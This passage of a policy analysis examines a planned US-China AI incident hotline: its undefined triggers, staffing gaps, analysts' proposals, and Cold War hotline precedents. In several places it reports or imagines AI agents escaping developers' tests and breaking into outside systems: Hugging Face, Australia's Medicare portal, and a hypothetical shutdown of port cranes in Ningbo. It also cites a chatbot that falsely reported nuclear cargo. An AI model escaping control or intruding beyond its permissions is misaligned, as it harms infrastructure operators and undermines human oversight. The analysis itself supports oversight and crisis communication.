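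The dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it did. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). CNA expects Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a convenient occasion to announce any contact points the two teams have agreed on.

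### Six questions for the channel

| Question | What the governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | "AI incidents"; in Bessent's speech, serious incidents involving a country's own models | Any definition or threshold |
| Who tells whom? | Each government tells the other | The offices at each end, and who reports to them |
| How fast? | "Promptly", in Bessent's speech | A deadline, and when it starts |
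| Who may order what? | Nothing | Any duty to act on a warning |
| What crosses borders? | Warnings; probably testing methods | The contents of a message, technical evidence, expert help |
| Funded, rehearsed, enforced? | Nothing | Staff, budget, test calls, consequences for silence |

The public statements made in Shenzhen and over the following days filled none of these gaps. The governments may have settled some of them privately, and keeping a duty officer's number secret would be sensible. They have less reason to keep secret which kinds of incident count, because companies would need to know this to report them.

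It is also hard to guess which American office would answer the hotline. Bessent leads the dialogue, but the Treasury does not normally handle computer break-ins. The cybersecurity agency CISA does, but Ordoñez and Myre note that it has had no director since Trump returned to office. Trump also dismissed the White House cyber director in November. In China, the Cyberspace Administration already receives reports of network failures and would be a natural choice. But Wang Zhiyuan (2026) wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a Chinese commentary on the September agreement, that Beijing had not made clear who would handle the hotline.

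If an AI agent escaped from a company's test in Seattle and stopped the cranes at a container port in Ningbo, China's reporting rules would require the port to tell the authorities within hours. Beijing would soon know about the damage but not the cause, and officials there might reasonably suspect an American cyberattack. By Bessent's description, Washington would send the warning because the model is American. But Washington wouldn't know about the escape unless the company had noticed and reported it, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

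In such a case, the most useful first message would be a question from Beijing about whether the intruder is American. Neither text rules out such a question, but Bessent described only a country reporting on its own models. Hugging Face noticed its break-in before OpenAI did, so a channel that relies on the developer's government to call first would have gone unused in the meantime.

### What analysts say it needs

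Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes, and that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

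Neither country fully meets the first condition. The state laws in California and New York do not require anyone to send reports to Washington, and China's rules mainly cover damage to networks in China. If a Chinese company's AI agent hacked an American port, Beijing might have no report to share with Washington.

Setting a threshold for using the channel will be difficult because even analysts who favour the channel expect different ones. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. With the lower threshold, the two governments might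 exchange many messages about minor intrusions, which would be tedious but would give staff on both sides some practice.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident without admitting hostility, but it will rarely report an attack it ordered, and it may not know about an attack by criminals. The channel therefore seems best suited to accidents. Bessent described a wider scope, saying future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

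Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists requirements similar to Triolo's in its commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It calls on the two countries to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item is more ambitious than anything Bessent has described. People involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told the author that time had been too short in September for specifics.

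Wang thinks a likely point of disagreement is who decides whether an incident is serious. If each government decides for itself, either can stay silent by calling an incident minor. Italy's expert saw the same weakness in the draft nuclear treaty in 1986. If the victim decides, Washington could demand an explanation for every intrusion that seemed to come from China. As a compromise, each side could report its own serious incidents and also promise to answer the other's queries within a fixed time, even if only to say that it does not know yet.

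### Whether it is useful without these

In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The channel might help even if it were only a known phone number and an official willing to answer, with no agreed definition of an incident. Both governments would also learn from the first calls what they needed to put in writing.

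Sceptics doubt that either side would say anything important, since a warning can reveal what a country's best models can do. McGuire, who has warned that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety", suggested after the September summit that the relationship may not allow much more than the summit's limited results. He also thinks dialogue could build some confidence. A false reassurance could do more harm than silence. If Washington said that no American model was involved in the Ningbo case and had to correct itself nine days later, Beijing would be less likely to believe its next message.

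The sceptics have the better argument if the offices at both ends are uninformed. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said before the agreement that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and how much each government prioritised it. Even good staff would need to be able to call the developers and get an answer the same day.

### Do such lines last?

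The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 is the encouraging precedent. Like the AI channel, it had no defined trigger, and its founding memorandum said only that it was for use "in time of emergency". But each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and an annex described the cables and teleprinters. Operators tested the line every hour, and it stayed in service after the Soviet Union dissolved. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, which Israeli forces had attacked, so that Moscow would not misread the flight.

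This precedent suggests that governments can leave the trigger vague if they are strict about staffing and testing. However, Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, while in an AI emergency the two governments may not know whose agent is loose. A leader also can't offer an assurance about something a private company has not yet noticed.

Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. The two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks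 did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The equipment worked in these cases, but Beijing chose not to talk, either to express displeasure or because officials had no instructions. It could do the same with AI. The new channel may have an advantage because it grew out of trade talks, which China left out of its 2022 cancellations. But the two countries also have trade disputes. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing sees the infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to.

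Either government would probably be less likely to suspend a daily-tested line between technical staff as a political gesture than to cancel a meeting of senior officials, because few people would notice. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent got into a military network, the governments would need both channels, and the people using each would have to know what was being said on the other.

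### Did the scientists shape it?

The two governments' AI passages do not mention the scientists' dialogues, and no American or Chinese official appears to have publicly credited the dialogues with the channel. The dates also make it less likely that the channel came directly from the dialogues. Officials discussed an emergency channel at Woodside ten months before the Venice meeting. The first scientists' dialogue took place two weeks before Woodside, but its participants did not call for a hotline in their statement.

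The clearest test of the scientists' early influence went badly. In March 2024 they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers. Two months later in Geneva, by American accounts, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical. They may have been different officials, or diplomats more interested in chips, but the enthusiasm from the private meeting had not become China's negotiating position.

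Events explain the timing better, since officials named Mythos as the reason for reviving the channel in May. The agents' break-ins over the summer came too late to have started the process, but they gave both sides a concrete example of what the line would be for. Bessent's list of threats begins with uncontrollable agents.

Wang offers another explanation, citing a CNN report of 18 September that an AI chatbot had wrongly told American military analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to CNN, a senior analyst stopped a boarding operation at the last moment. The talks in New York began two days after the report. Wang acknowledges that neither government has linked the two, and American officials were already discussing the channel in May.

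The scientists' influence on Chinese thinking about loss of control is more plausible. Between Geneva and the 2026 summits, Beijing moved from treating the danger as theoretical to having Xi raise human control at the White House. Several signatories of the Venice statement, including Xue Lan, advise the Chinese government. But the reports of models that escaped tests would have pushed officials the same way, and no published document separates the two effects. Yuyuan Tantian consulted a central participant in US-China Track II talks before listing what the November dialogue should settle. This shows that such people are listened to, but the list came out after the governments had agreed on the channel.

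Unofficial groups could be more useful now than they were before September, because the governments have left the technical details open. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams already compare how each side understands AI terms, and "incident" would be an obvious next term. These groups could also draft a one-page first message with spaces for the time, the networks affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to call. Bessent's and He's teams could adopt it without saying where it came from.
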